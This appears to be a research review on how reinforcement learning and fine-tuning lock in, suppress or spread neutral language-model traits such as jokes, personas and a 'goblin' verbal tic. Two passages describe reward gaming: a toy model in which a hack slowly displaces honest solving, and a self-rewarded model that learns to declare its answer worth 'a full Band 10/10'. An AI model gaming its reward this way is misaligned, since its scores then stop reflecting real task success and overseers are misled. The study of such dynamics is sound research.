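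A developer who wants to keep a minority style has some reason to prefer fitting the model fully to reweighted answers over taking plain gradient steps. The starting point matters more under plain gradient steps. If a round of SFT swapped the probabilities of A and B before reinforcement learning, the success rate would be the same, but B would come to dominate.

### Toy models of the starting point

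Geodesic, an AI safety research group, explored these effects in a LessWrong post by simulating policies that choose among three actions. In the first case, two actions earn the same reward and the third earns less. When the simulation follows the exact gradient, whichever good action starts out more likely comes to dominate. Geodesic proves that the ratio of that action's probability to the other good action's keeps rising if training moves in infinitely small steps. The logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the two actions' shared advantage times the difference between their probabilities, and both factors are positive as long as the worse action has some probability left. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

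The post then starts the two good actions with equal probabilities and estimates the gradient from small groups of samples. Runs from this starting point end with very different mixtures of the two actions. If an action happens to appear more often in the first few groups, it becomes more likely, so later groups contain more of it. Larger groups and smaller learning rates reduce the variation between runs.

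Geodesic applies this to a model that could complete a coding task while feeling happy or while feeling distressed. Both earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning could greatly strengthen whichever habit the model already had. In a further version, the model has two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that begin with different shares of the two motives look identical throughout training, but in each run the motive that began with the larger share becomes dominant. A developer could not tell from the reward curves that the models will behave differently on other tasks.

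The post also considers rewards that are nearly equal. In its example, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80 per cent of the problems, while a hack always earns 1. If a model fails 90 per cent of the time, solves the task honestly 9 per cent of the time and hacks 1 per cent of the time, the first gradient step raises the honest logit about seven times as much as the hacking one, so the model learns the honest method first. Once failures are rare, the honest method earns close to the average reward, and hacking slowly replaces it. With the exact gradient, the model always ends up choosing the highest-reward action. Lock-in can therefore be permanent only between traits with exactly equal rewards, although a small difference may take longer to matter than any real run lasts.

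Geodesic says that these models, which have three actions and one task, don't prove that the same thing happens in language models. The exact dynamics also depend on the softmax arrangement. Geodesic cites one demonstration in language models. Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to build models that mixed several patterns of behaviour, and found similar dynamics when they applied reinforcement learning. Those models were artificial, and Geodesic would like to see more natural examples.

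A more direct test is on the post's list of future projects. Researchers would use SFT to give models a habit that does not affect reward, such as referring to bugs as goblins in their reasoning, vary how often the habit appears at the start, and measure its rate again after reinforcement learning. If the habit persisted, its final rate would match its initial rate in each model. Lock-in would make rare habits rarer and common ones more common. Drift would make runs that began at the same rate end at different rates.

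One experiment with real models shows that an uninformative reward can still change behaviour in a consistent direction. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post reviewing RLVR research, describes a study called *Spurious Rewards*, in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when their rewards were random. The effect did not carry over to other models. The proposed explanation for the improvement is that training suppressed behaviours that were already unlikely. The A and B arithmetic cannot account for this, because a random reward gives every style an average advantage of zero, so some other part of the training procedure must have favoured common behaviour.

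### Sixty runs with a self-made reward

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, on scores the model gave its own answers. Most of the 2,400 prompts concerned the model, with questions about AI risk, its welfare and its inner life, and some were moral dilemmas. The model rated each answer from 0 to 9 after writing it. It was given no criteria, and GRPO used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number. In half of the 60 runs, when the model was asked for a rating, it was also told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, it was only asked what reward it would give its response.

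Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but after 600 steps the models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and others expressed loyalty to the Party or produced strings of hyphenated words. The starting model always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and many claimed feelings or consciousness. Zhong notes that many of the trained models tended to answer "yes" to any question, which inflates the count of such claims.

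Each half of the experiment contained 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, so chance must have started the divergence within each half. But the personas could also influence the reward, because a persona affects how a model rates its own answers. A persona that produces answers the model rates highly can therefore reinforce itself. One run learned to announce that its answer was a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10", which the self-made reward clearly favoured. Each model's rating standard changed as the model did, so the runs were soon training on different rewards. The experiment shows drift under a reward that can amplify it, but does not measure how far a persona would drift under a fixed outside check that did not depend on persona.

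Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of its design choices separately. A cleaner version would use the same prompts and 60 seeds, with an outside grader whose scores do not depend on persona. The closest existing evidence is Sullivan and Koller's finding that separate runs rewarded for correct final answers developed distinct language, but they tracked wording rather than character.

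### What holds neutral traits in place

A KL penalty counters both drift and lock-in. In the A and B example, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has the reference model's ratio of 3, so the penalty pulls the ratio back whenever training moves it away. The reward is the same for both styles, so it doesn't offset this pull. But the pull may be weak. If a neutral trait rises from 20 to 80 per cent of answers and nothing else changes, the KL distance grows by about 0.83. With β at 0.001, the added penalty is less than a thousandth of the reward for one passing program, and random pushes could easily overcome the pull.

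Many recent recipes have no KL penalty, so the main restraint on the model is that it trains on its own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original policy, even without a penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. It improved the model on the new task while barely changing its scores on the unrelated benchmarks, whereas SFT achieved similar improvements but lowered those scores substantially. They found the same difference in a robot-control model.

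A comparison of four methods on the science questions tested which part of reinforcement learning led to less forgetting. Two methods trained the model on its own samples, one with negative scores for wrong answers and one without. The other two trained it on examples from elsewhere, again one with negative examples and one without. Models trained on their own samples stayed closer to the original policy and forgot less. Lambert also links the difference in forgetting to the source of the samples.

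Another of their experiments directly parallels styles A and B. A small network looked at handwritten digits and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it could correctly answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Reinforcement learning rewarded all of these equally. One version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, which forced a large change that the task did not need. The further a trained network moved from the original, measured by KL distance on the digit task, the more it forgot about a separate task, recognizing items of clothing. A curve based on that distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

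Reinforcement learning did not find the closest solution, however. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network's probabilities least, and a network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Their theorem about closeness treats each training step as two operations. The first filters out failing answers, which turns probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for failing answers into 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The second fits the policy to this filtered target. If each fit is exact, or the total error over all steps stays finite, training converges to the successful policy closest to the original, with A and B still in a ratio of 3 to 1. This condition helps explain how the theorem can be compatible with lock-in.

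A plain gradient step only partly fits the policy to the target. It moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the target and current probabilities, which is 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, so the ratio of A to B overshoots 3 and reaches 3.4. If training continued towards the same target, the ratio would eventually return to 3. Reinforcement learning instead draws new samples from the updated policy, so the next target has a ratio of 3.4 and each overshoot carries over into the next step. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks do not generally meet the theorem's assumptions about which policies a model can represent.

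A small KL distance limits how far a trait can move on the prompts where researchers measure it, because the distance between two policies' full answers is at least as large as the distance between their trait rates. If the average KL distance from the old policy is 0.05 per answer, a trait that began at 20 per cent can rise to about 33 per cent at most. At a distance of 1, it could rise to about 86 per cent. Over an answer of 2,000 tokens, a distance of 1 is only 0.0005 per token, so two models can be very similar token by token and still differ greatly in a trait. The limit also does not apply to prompts outside the measured set. The finding that old skills survive is therefore encouraging for neutral traits, but the benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, not jokes or preferences.

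### What small weight changes show about traits

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. Since most weights stayed the same, one might expect most traits to stay the same too.

Much of this apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the numbers. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged after rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse.

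Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure designed for bfloat16. Between 36 and 92 per cent of stored weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT, but the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that rounding cannot fully explain the sparsity, because RLVR concentrates its visible changes in particular regions of the weights. Five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer the overlap was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.43 expected by chance. They attribute this partly to a limit on how far each training step can move the policy, but many small steps in one direction can still add up to a large change.

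A second line of evidence concerns the directions in which training changes the weights. The change in each weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. The number of parts needed is the rank of the change. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest part for each matrix, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning. The method did not work for SFT, whose weight changes were ten to a hundred times larger.

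Mukherjee and colleagues describe the updates as nearly full-rank. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' result, because an update can contain many small parts while nearly all of its effect on reasoning comes from one large part. The smaller parts might affect traits. Cai and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the reduced model would joke as often as the fully trained one. Researchers could check this by measuring how often each trait appears in both models.

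A low-rank change can also have a large effect on a trait. Adding a single persona vector to a model's activations can noticeably strengthen a trait, and a rank-one change to a weight matrix has a similar effect when the right input pattern appears. The size of the weight change was a poor predictor even of forgetting. In the digit experiment, three measures of that size accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that models could forget after small changes and not after large ones. Evidence about how often a trait appears therefore has to come mainly from the model's outputs.

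*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* suggests, in what its author calls "watercooler talk", that reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a model uses directions it already has, while SFT changes the directions themselves. If so, a model might keep the same set of characters through RLVR, but how often each one appears could change a great deal. The author is unsure whether the pattern holds over longer training, and a commenter argues that enough RLVR could build new behaviour from scratch.

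Zhu and colleagues' measurements give some reason for caution about long runs. In three models trained for fewer steps from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, between 45 and 54 per cent of the weights were unchanged. The figures were 38 and 36 per cent for two versions of a model from a much longer project, which ran for over 3,000 steps. That project also used a wider mix of tasks, so length alone may not explain the difference.

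## How training removes a trait: cost, penalty and overwriting

The coding model might stop joking because jokes lower its reward, because training on something else disturbs the weights that produce them, or because weight decay gradually shrinks those weights. The cause affects whether the jokes can return.

### Costs and penalties

A trait that lowers success becomes rarer, though often slowly. Suppose responses with the trait succeed half as often as responses without it on a single pass-or-fail task. Under the best KL-penalized policy for that task, the trait keeps at least half its original odds, and it can disappear completely only if responses with it always fail. Selection against less harmful traits has to build up over many tasks.

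Length penalties can act faster because they apply even to tasks the model always solves. The formula in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each correct answer's length with the average for correct answers in its group. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of those lengths, then uses the result to lower the reward for long answers and raise it for short ones, mainly on simple questions. Wrong answers get no length penalty.

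Suppose all eight of the coding model's programs pass and are the same length, except that two have an extra 80 tokens of banter. Without a length penalty, GRPO gives every program a score of 0. With the penalty, and GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, the two joking programs score about −1.73 and the others +0.58. The division cancels out both the strength of the penalty and the length of the banter, so a weaker penalty or only 8 tokens of banter would give the same scores. In practice, programs also differ in length for other reasons, so a short joke would lower a program's score much less.

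The same arithmetic applies when a grader penalizes a style. If the grader takes 0.01 off for a joke and all eight programs pass, the scores are again −1.73 for the joking programs and +0.58 for the rest. If half the programs fail, the same 0.01 changes a joking program's score by only about 0.02. A small penalty can therefore remove a trait from a model's answers to problems it already solves, but barely affect it on harder ones.

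Length penalties remove a lot of text. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks. A penalty on the length of the whole answer cut average length from 9,988 to 5,146 tokens, while average accuracy barely changed (42.3 to 42.6 per cent). Answers shrank by 68 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems the model mostly solved, and by 33 per cent on a much harder coding benchmark. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about four points, so some of the removed text had been useful there.

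*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a length penalty shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. More capable models may have more unnecessary text to cut. Many designs also relax the penalty on difficult problems, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), so a wordy habit could persist there. None of these results shows which habits disappeared, because a model can save tokens by dropping repeated checks while keeping its jokes, or by making the jokes shorter.

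### Staying in character after RLVR

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined in *PerMix-RLVR* whether RLVR makes models less responsive to personas, meaning roles that a system prompt assigns, such as a physics professor or a kindergartener. They gave released models 16 personas and divided each model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. A ratio of 1 means the persona made no difference to accuracy.

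On MATH-500, the ratio was 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no RLVR, and 0.96 for Qwen3 8B, which learned from the outputs of a larger model trained with RLVR. But Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.93 without RLVR, so general ability may explain much of the difference.

The ratio also measures accuracy, and a model can become equally accurate in every role without losing any of them. Suppose a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time as a kindergartener and 50 per cent of the time as a professor, a ratio of 0.6. If training includes both personas, the ideal penalized policy with β = 0.25 solves it about 96 and 98 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.98, but could still talk exactly like a kindergartener in the first role.

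Oh and colleagues tested manner directly by having another model judge which of two answers to a mathematics problem sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50 per cent of comparisons and the RLVR-trained Qwen3 32B in 33 per cent, with the rest tied. The two models also differ in size, maker and data, so the gap may not be due to RLVR.

A controlled experiment by Oh and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K word problems, one with SFT on the written solutions, one with ordinary RLVR, and one with PerMix-RLVR, which adds a randomly chosen persona to every training prompt but still rewards only the correct answer. They used PersonaGym, a role-playing test, to rate how consistently each model kept to an assigned identity and how well its language suited the role.

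| Training | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Worst/best persona, MATH-500 | Persona consistency | Language suits role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT | 75.8% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| RLVR | 86.1% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 86.4% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 | 2.44 |

Ordinary RLVR made the model slightly less sensitive to personas on MATH-500 and slightly worse at playing them. The consistency score fell by only 4 per cent, from 3.19 to 3.06, which may be noise. All the PersonaGym averages fit a total of 32 ratings per measure, which would be two judges each rating 16 personas. If so, the consistency ratings fell by a total of only four points. The score for suitable language fell more, by 13 per cent, but the average over all five PersonaGym measures rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. On easy coding problems, RLVR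 made accuracy slightly more sensitive to personas, with the ratio falling from 0.741 to 0.721.

Llama's ability to adopt a trait on request declined. The experiment did not measure its default manner, which could have stayed the same or even become stronger. PerMix-RLVR used the same reward for correct answers and ended with higher consistency than the starting model, so that reward does not have to weaken role-playing. Oh and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLVR adjusts only the styles a model uses without a persona, so personas at test time require styles that training never covered. A developer who wants a model to keep a range of manners could therefore start by including them in the training prompts.

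### Does a less sociable manner help reasoning?

If sociable models reasoned worse, rewarding correct answers would select against sociability. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) report a "Suppression Advantage", in which models with weaker social traits tend to reason better. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as legal opinions or technical forums, with about 69 million tokens from each source. They then gave each version a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

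The study's own figures do not support a general advantage for unsociable models. Extraversion correlated at 0.43 with scores on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, but that correlation depends on the original Llama model, which was both the most extraverted and the best at these questions. Among the 11 retrained versions alone, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.06. The main example of the supposed advantage is a version trained on technical forums, which scored 27.4 per cent with an extraversion of 2.91, but another version with the same extraversion scored 24.7 per cent.

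The personality scores are also hard to interpret because they all lie fairly close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, which is what random answers would produce. No version was trained with reinforcement learning, and the text that changed a version's personality score could also have changed its knowledge. The study therefore gives little reason to expect RLVR to make models less sociable.

### Overwriting by new training

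In Oh and colleagues' experiment, SFT lowered persona consistency by 0.66, five times as much as RLVR did. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new task. The old ability and the new task use the same weights, and nothing in the new training loss protects the old ability. If a developer fine-tuned the coding model on legal summaries, updates that made legal prose more likely could weaken its jokes, even though no example involved code.

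Part of the loss in Oh and colleagues' experiment probably occurred because the model learned to imitate the neutral style of the GSM8K solutions. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the solutions in the voices of assigned personas, SFT on them raised consistency to 3.31. A developer cannot judge the effect of SFT on a trait from the amount of training alone, because the style of the examples can determine whether SFT weakens or strengthens the trait.

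Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested something closer to accidental loss in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to respond safely to harmful requests, using four sets of examples that ranged from a fixed template to varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, which contains general instructions unrelated to safety. The models became less safe, and those trained on more uniform examples lost their safe behaviour faster, even when compared at the same level of safety.

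Their theory offers a reason. It splits the effect of SFT into a part that depends on the new examples and a part that depends only on the model's current outputs. In a simplified version, the second part pulls against a trait with a strength of

p × C(with) − (1 − p) × C(without)

where p is the trait's rate and C measures how concentrated a group of answers is. To compute C, one squares the probability of each possible next token within that group and adds up the squares. If all answers with the trait begin with the same token, C is 1, and if they divide equally among ten tokens, C is 0.1.

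Suppose a trait appears in 90 per cent of answers, and the rest are split equally among ten openings. If the trait is a stock phrase that always begins the same way, the pull is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.89. If the trait is also split equally among ten openings, the pull is only 0.08. A catchphrase should therefore be easier to overwrite than a general manner that can be expressed in many ways. Huang and colleagues did not measure this pull directly in the large models, but the faster losses after uniform training fit the prediction.

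RLVR usually causes less of this damage than SFT because the model trains on its own samples, which Shenfeld and colleagues found keeps it closer to its starting policy. Recipes that alternate reinforcement learning with SFT lose some of that protection each time they return to SFT.

### Weight decay and cleanup

Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each training step. Gradient updates restore the weights that help reduce the loss, while those that no longer help keep shrinking. This could in principle remove a trait that has no effect on reward, much as bacteria can lose functions they no longer use.

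The best-known example comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that such networks can memorize their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarizes Nanda and colleagues' 2023 explanation, in which the network gradually forms a general circuit for computing the answer. In a later phase called cleanup, it loses the memorized solutions, which the circuit has made unnecessary.

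*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the delay between when a network memorizes its examples and when it starts learning again. After memorization, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and weight decay alone shrinks the memorizing layers. If each step removes a fraction λ of their size, at most (1 − λ)^t of their original size remains after t steps. Halving the size takes about 0.69/λ steps, so halving the decay doubles the delay. Eventually the layers become too small to hold all the memorized answers. The training loss then rises slightly, and the network starts learning again.

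The settings determine whether this happens within a run. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 1,890 small transformers trained on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Near the boundary between networks that only memorized and those that went on to generalize, halving the weight decay required roughly doubling the learning rate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that pruned networks, which keep only part of the original, matched the full networks more closely when weight decay was stronger, as one would expect if decay had already weakened the parts that pruning removed.

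Weight decay is much less likely to remove a trait during the reinforcement learning of a language model. Oh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1. At each step, their optimizer shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the product of the two, or one millionth. A weight that received no other updates would take about 690,000 steps to halve, and a run of 3,000 steps would shrink it by 0.3 per cent. If a run stored its weights only in bfloat16, rounding would cancel even that shrinkage.

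In their experiment, weight decay also acted in the opposite direction. They froze the original weights and trained adapters, which are small matrices added to those weights. Weight decay shrinks the adapters, which moves the model back towards its starting behaviour, including its old traits.

Pretraining uses larger learning rates and many more steps, so weight decay matters more there, but it also keeps training the model to predict jokes. Even if a long reinforcement learning run used strong decay, the weights that produce jokes might survive because they also help the model understand informal requests. The arithmetic networks had only one task, so their memorized solutions had no other use.

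### Gone or only suppressed

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining. They treat training as a form of data compression. Because there is far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data, later training degrades a model's fit to the fine-tuning data more readily than its fit to the pretraining data.

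To test this, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected responses from each. Across all the models and datasets they tried, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse, so it was easier to return to earlier behavior than to move toward later behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes another of their experiments, in which models that had trained on more positive data performed better at first but got worse faster when later data pushed them in the opposite direction.

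The effect of this tendency on a trait depends on whether the trait came from pretraining or SFT. Later training could easily bring back the coding model's jokes if it learned to joke during pretraining and SFT suppressed them, but could just as easily remove them if SFT introduced them. How well a deliberately trained character survives is a separate question.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a behaviour leaves anything behind in a model after it seems to have gone. In one version, they fine-tuned models on positive film reviews, which made the models' writing more positive. They then fine-tuned the models on negative reviews until the measured sentiment was back near its original level, and finally on positive reviews again. Models that had trained longer on positive reviews in the first stage became positive faster in the third, even though all the models started that stage with similar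 scores. The same happened when the experiment began with negative reviews, and when it tested safe behaviour or broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples.

A trait may therefore remain even after its rate has returned to its original level, because the weights can still differ in a way that makes relearning quicker. Huang and colleagues also found that the reversal was fast, however long the first stage had lasted. So long training can leave a trait that is easy to suppress and restore.

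These experiments used SFT, models of at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short runs. A similar test of reinforcement learning could penalize the coding model's jokes until they are rare, then fine-tune the model on a few joking programs. A second model, with the same low joke rate but no history of joking more often, would get the same fine-tuning. If the first model learns to joke faster, reinforcement learning only suppressed the jokes. If both learn at the same speed, that is evidence of removal, although a different kind of retraining might still reveal a trace.

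### Variety within a model and differences between models

If training strips away unneeded traits, it would not necessarily make models more alike, because each model can lose variety without becoming more like the others. For example, if each model always used one metaphor for time, none would have any variety, but they could all use different metaphors.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported uniformity both within and between models. They converted answers to open-ended prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also very similar. In their main example, they described 25 models' metaphors for time as forming two clusters, the river and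 the weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a similar average of 0.805 within 15 newer models but questioned what it means. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20 to 32 per cent of these also exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison implied, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be.

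In the time example, Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study's models and weaving in only 3 per cent. The rest contained many uncommon metaphors. They also found that prompting models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the variety of each model's embeddings by about two thirds, averaged over 12 topics. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. The models could therefore still produce at least some of the missing variety, which fits suppression better than complete loss.

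Much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output variety after each stage for two versions of a model. SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety in the version trained to reason at length, and 38 per cent in the version trained to follow instructions directly. DPO then removed more in the instruction-following version than in the reasoning version. A narrower range can also mean that a trait has become stronger, since lock-in makes common styles more common.

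Models are still easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The differences were largely in word choice, but they persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used text that models wrote with almost no prompt, and its classifier identified the model family 80.4 per cent of the time and the exact model 49.6 per cent of the time.

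Measurements over time show why both findings can hold. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model per year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026, on 25 measures of content and style. Variety within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. The models' answers became 10 per cent closer in overall meaning, but the difference in how they ended their answers grew by 169 per cent.

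Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, also found that creative answers from different model families had grown closer in meaning over three years. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that many models shifted from formal prose in 2024 to more direct, argumentative prose in 2026, although each kept a recognizable style of its own.

Qiu and colleagues also compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The models' answers became closer in meaning after DPO and slightly closer again after RLVR. But their openings and closings, which had become distinctive during SFT, differed even more by the end. A particular closing phrase doesn't help a model pass a check on its final answer to a mathematics problem, so if training generally stripped away traits the task didn't need, these habits should have become weaker or more alike.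 But the comparison covers only two models, and the preference data may have rewarded some of the habits.

One recent case suggests that a model family's recognizable style can change in a single release. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the source of a text without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by Kimi K2.6 to their developer, Moonshot. But the three strongest detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude.

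The detectors may partly have defaulted to a familiar company when given text from an unfamiliar model. But they also found more of Claude's habits, including its dry wit, in K3 than in earlier Kimi models, and a separate analysis of style showed the same shift. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's outputs. If that training caused the shift, imitation replaced much of the Kimi models' manner with Claude's in a single release.

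## How rewarded habits spread to situations where they earn nothing

Rewarding a habit in one setting can make it more common in settings where nobody rewards it. In the best-documented case, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins in its metaphors in late 2025.

### The goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

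The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where the words came from. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response there as elsewhere.

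OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. Comparing answers within each task is the right test for methods like GRPO.

The reward explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI tracked the words over training with and without the prompt. Although the reward applied only with the prompt, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2 to 6 per cent, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent. For rare words, equal proportional growth means a nearly equal rise in log-odds, so almost all of the change, measured in log-odds,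 carried over to conversations without the prompt.

The habit could also spread through SFT. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a later model can learn the tic by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

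OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures, filtered creature words out of its training data, and added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex.

The goblin case shows that a habit can grow across several releases of a heavily trained commercial model, in conversations where it earns nothing. It doesn't show an unrewarded trait growing by itself, because mentions of goblins did earn reward in some situations. GPT-5.5 may have received both the goblin-friendly reward and the goblin-filled data, and OpenAI described no training run with only one of them, so it is less clear how much each contributed. OpenAI also published its account too early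 to show whether the habit fades in models that never receive the reward.

### Why some habits stay in their context

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the goblin habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, and then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

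How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 51 per cent under others. When it was trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly did not spread, and the rate was 62 percentage points lower under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under an ordinary prompt changes this shared persona, while training under an unusual prompt mainly changes something specific to that prompt. To test this, they trained 120 models, covering four behaviours and 15 prompts, and measured how far each prompt moved the original model's activations from their default. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the trained behaviour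 stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

On this account, the goblin habit in OpenAI's models should have stayed confined to the Nerdy prompt. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why it might have spread. They first taught a model the habit with no system prompt, then continued the same training under a more distinctive prompt. The second stage raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46 to 68 per cent. Without the first stage, it left that rate at 0.4 per cent. So if OpenAI's models already mentioned goblins occasionally by default, perhaps because of recycled SFT data, rewarding the habit only under the Nerdy prompt could have increased it under all prompts. This is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation and OpenAI's models learned it partly from rewards.

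### Features that link one behaviour to another

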